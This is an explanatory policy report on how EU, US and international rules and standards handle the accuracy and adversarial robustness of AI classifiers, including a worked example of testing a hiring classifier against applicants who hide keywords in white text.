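The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

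The amendment postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 72, so the monitoring duty has formally applied since August 2026. It covers few systems until the classification rules start. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring classifier in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change, so it is unclear how many new models a company could release under the exemption.

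For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. Only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. National authorities can demand the documents later, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

For Annex I products, the AI Act's requirements become part of the product's existing safety assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following official standards. The Act keeps this option only for manufacturers that also apply standards or Commission specifications covering all its technical requirements for high-risk systems. If there is still no standard or specification for cybersecurity in August 2028, manufacturers that would have used this option will need an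 outside assessor.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing laws for these products already give equal protection, and it can limit the duties in Articles 9 and 15 in those cases.

### The unfinished European standards

A harmonised standard turns a legal duty into technical steps. Companies don't have to follow it, but if the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

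EN 18286 is the only one of these standards finished so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, when it gained legal effect. The standard covers the quality-management system that Article 17 requires, including governance, documentation and control of the system's life cycle. A company that follows it can show that it organises its testing properly, but gets no presumption that its classifier resists attack.

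In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed the standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) as drafts. In October, European Parliament Research still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft standard could skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first edition may therefore still contain a weak attack test even if an expert points out the weakness during the enquiry.

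A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as long as its declaration of conformity covers the protection that Article 15 demands. This route doesn't cover accuracy or tolerance of faults. Standards supporting the Act are at an early stage, since the first one came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

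### Planned updates to medical devices in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, normally requires manufacturers to make a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for a classifier that needs regular retraining. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

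A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, and its maker plans to retrain it for new models of scanner. The protocol might require a test on 500 new X-rays of collapsed lungs, with the whole 95% confidence interval for recall above 90%. A measured recall of 93% would pass, because the interval starts at about 90.8%, but 92% would fail, because the interval starts at about 89.6%. If the retrained classifier passes this and the protocol's other tests, the maker can release it under the plan without a new submission, but not if it fails any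 of them.

This is a release gate that a regulator has reviewed in advance. The guidance sets no minimum recall, but the manufacturer has to propose one and persuade the FDA that it is high enough. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for Annex III systems, without the outside review. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in its first assessment don't require a new assessment.

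The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices lists data poisoning and evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider, but a change control plan doesn't have to include an attack test. Such a test could easily become one of the plan's pass criteria, but the manufacturer or an FDA reviewer would have to suggest it.

### Models in US banks

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, a 2011 document known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued the new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The matching notice from the OCC, which regulates national banks, is *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

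Under the new guidance, testing may include data the model wasn't trained on and data from a later period. Validation, a critical review of the model's design and results, generally comes before first use, though a bank with an urgent need may use a model before then while limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The reviewers should have enough expertise, independence and influence to force a change. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with what happened and considers changes if the errors exceed the bank's own limits. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

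None of this guidance mentions simulated attacks. A bank could test its fraud classifier on last year's frauds, as the guidance suggests, and still learn little about how the classifier would perform against fraudsters who adapt to it.

The new guidance contains no enforceable standards. Ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism" by itself, though supervisors can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The new guidance also lets the timing of reviews vary with the model, while the 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year.

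Generative AI is outside its scope. A fraud classifier that a bank trains on its own payment records is covered, but a phishing classifier made by prompting a language model probably isn't. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to determine suitable controls for such tools through their general risk management. In April, the agencies planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative AI.

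### What the technical standards supply

International standards on robustness provide methods and vocabulary but don't set a pass mark. The most relevant is ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which include the proofs described earlier. The tester states a property, such as "no change of up to 2% in any sensor reading alters the answer", and the range of inputs over which it should hold, then tries to prove it. The standard doesn't specify how large the change should be or for what share of inputs the proof must succeed. The series is also written for neural networks, while many classifiers for tables and files use decision trees.

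Portail Qualité lists two other relevant projects as still in development in July 2026: ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI, and ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of classifiers. ISO/IEC 42001, which is already in use, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate for it shows that a company has a process, but not that any particular model passed an attack test.

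EN 304 223, a security baseline for AI from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to test a model's security before release and recommends using independent testers. It also calls for developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The standard is more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act about when to test, but it lets developers choose the attacks and decide what result is acceptable. It isn't one of the Act's harmonised standards.

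Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks, from the US standards institute NIST, gives testers a common vocabulary. A customer can use it to ask a supplier whether a figure of 70% comes from a white-box or a black-box test. The taxonomy has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't enforce it.

### The evidence for one high-risk classifier

Suppose a company starts selling software in January 2028 that sorts job applications into "invite" and "reject". This is an Annex III use, so all the high-risk duties apply and the company itself assesses the product. The likely attackers are applicants trying to make a weak application look strong, as in a case one practitioner reported in the industry survey.

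The company writes down its limit before testing. At most 15% of unqualified applicants may get an invitation, even if they alter their applications in any of five listed ways, such as hiding the text of the job advertisement in white letters. It then tests 1,000 applications that experienced recruiters have judged unqualified. These results are illustrative:

| Version | Invited, unaltered | Invited after at least one of the five edits |
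|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 23% |
| Reads only visible text | 8% | 11% |

The first version fails, and the second passes with some margin, since the 95% confidence interval around 11% has an upper limit of about 13%. The company must also check that the new version still invites qualified applicants, because a classifier that rejected everyone would get a perfect score on this test.

To show that it has met its duties, the company would need:

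- A risk assessment that names the likely attackers and explains any attack it decided not to test.
- A test plan with its measures and limits, dated before the tests.
- Signed and dated test reports, including accuracy for different groups of applicants and the results of the attack test.
- Records of where the training data came from, who labelled them, and how the company looked for errors, bias and poisoning.
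- A description of the security measures, such as the change to reading only visible text.
- Instructions that tell employers how accurate and secure the system is and when it works badly.
- A list of planned updates, with the tests that each must pass.
- A monitoring plan, a procedure for reporting incidents, and the quality-management documents.

Monitoring will be the hardest part, because employers hold most of the data and rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have performed. The company could ask employers to have recruiters review a random sample of rejected applications and to report any new trick they notice.

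The company could also have set its limit at 25% and released the first version. Nobody outside the company would have reviewed the limit before the sale, and an authority that objected later would have had to argue that it wasn't "appropriate".

### Should the law fix a number?

Companies' freedom to set their own limits is the main argument for a fixed minimum. A company pays for its own tests and defences, while the harm from a weak classifier may fall on others. A bank that loses money to fraud has a reason to set a demanding limit, but the maker of a hiring classifier loses little when an honest applicant loses an interview to someone who hid keywords in white text. A fixed number would also be easier to enforce, since an authority could repeat the test and compare the result.

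However, measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. If a law required 90% robust accuracy without specifying the attack, a company that tried only random edits could pass with a model whose accuracy an expert attacker would reduce to 60%. If the law did specify the attack, developers would learn to pass that particular test, as they can with any fixed release gate.

Numerical minimums for robust accuracy also become outdated quickly. On CIFAR-10, a minimum of 60% at the usual perturbation budget would have excluded the first model trained with PGD, but today's leader would pass easily. One of the MeanSparse models on RobustBench would have met a minimum of 70% under AutoAttack, then failed once testers designed an attack specifically for it. A company selling such a model could find that its product had become illegal even though the company hadn't changed it.

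A general minimum for robustness could do harm. If an X-ray classifier lost as much recall as robust ImageNet models lose in clean accuracy, it would miss about 85 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease. For a hospital whose images come only from its own scanners, that would be a lot of missed diagnoses to accept for protection against an unlikely attack.

Fixed limits work better for a narrow task with well-understood attacks. Under Google's rules for Android phones, for example, a fingerprint or face lock counts as "strong" only if basic fakes fool it no more than 7% of the time. Everyone agrees what the lock is for, and testers can make the same kinds of fake for every phone. A similar limit might suit identity checks by video, but not all the uses in Annex III.

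For most classifiers, regulators would do better to specify a testing procedure than a required score. They could require at least one attack designed for the system, a limit written down in advance, and an outside review of both. The FDA does something similar with planned updates. Reviews would be expensive because each needs one of the few people who understand attacks on models.

If Europe adopts numerical pass marks for robustness, they will probably appear first in the harmonised standards, which committees write outside the normal legislative process. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness about that work. Openness matters even for a standard with no pass mark, because whoever chooses the attack used in testing largely determines which models look safe.
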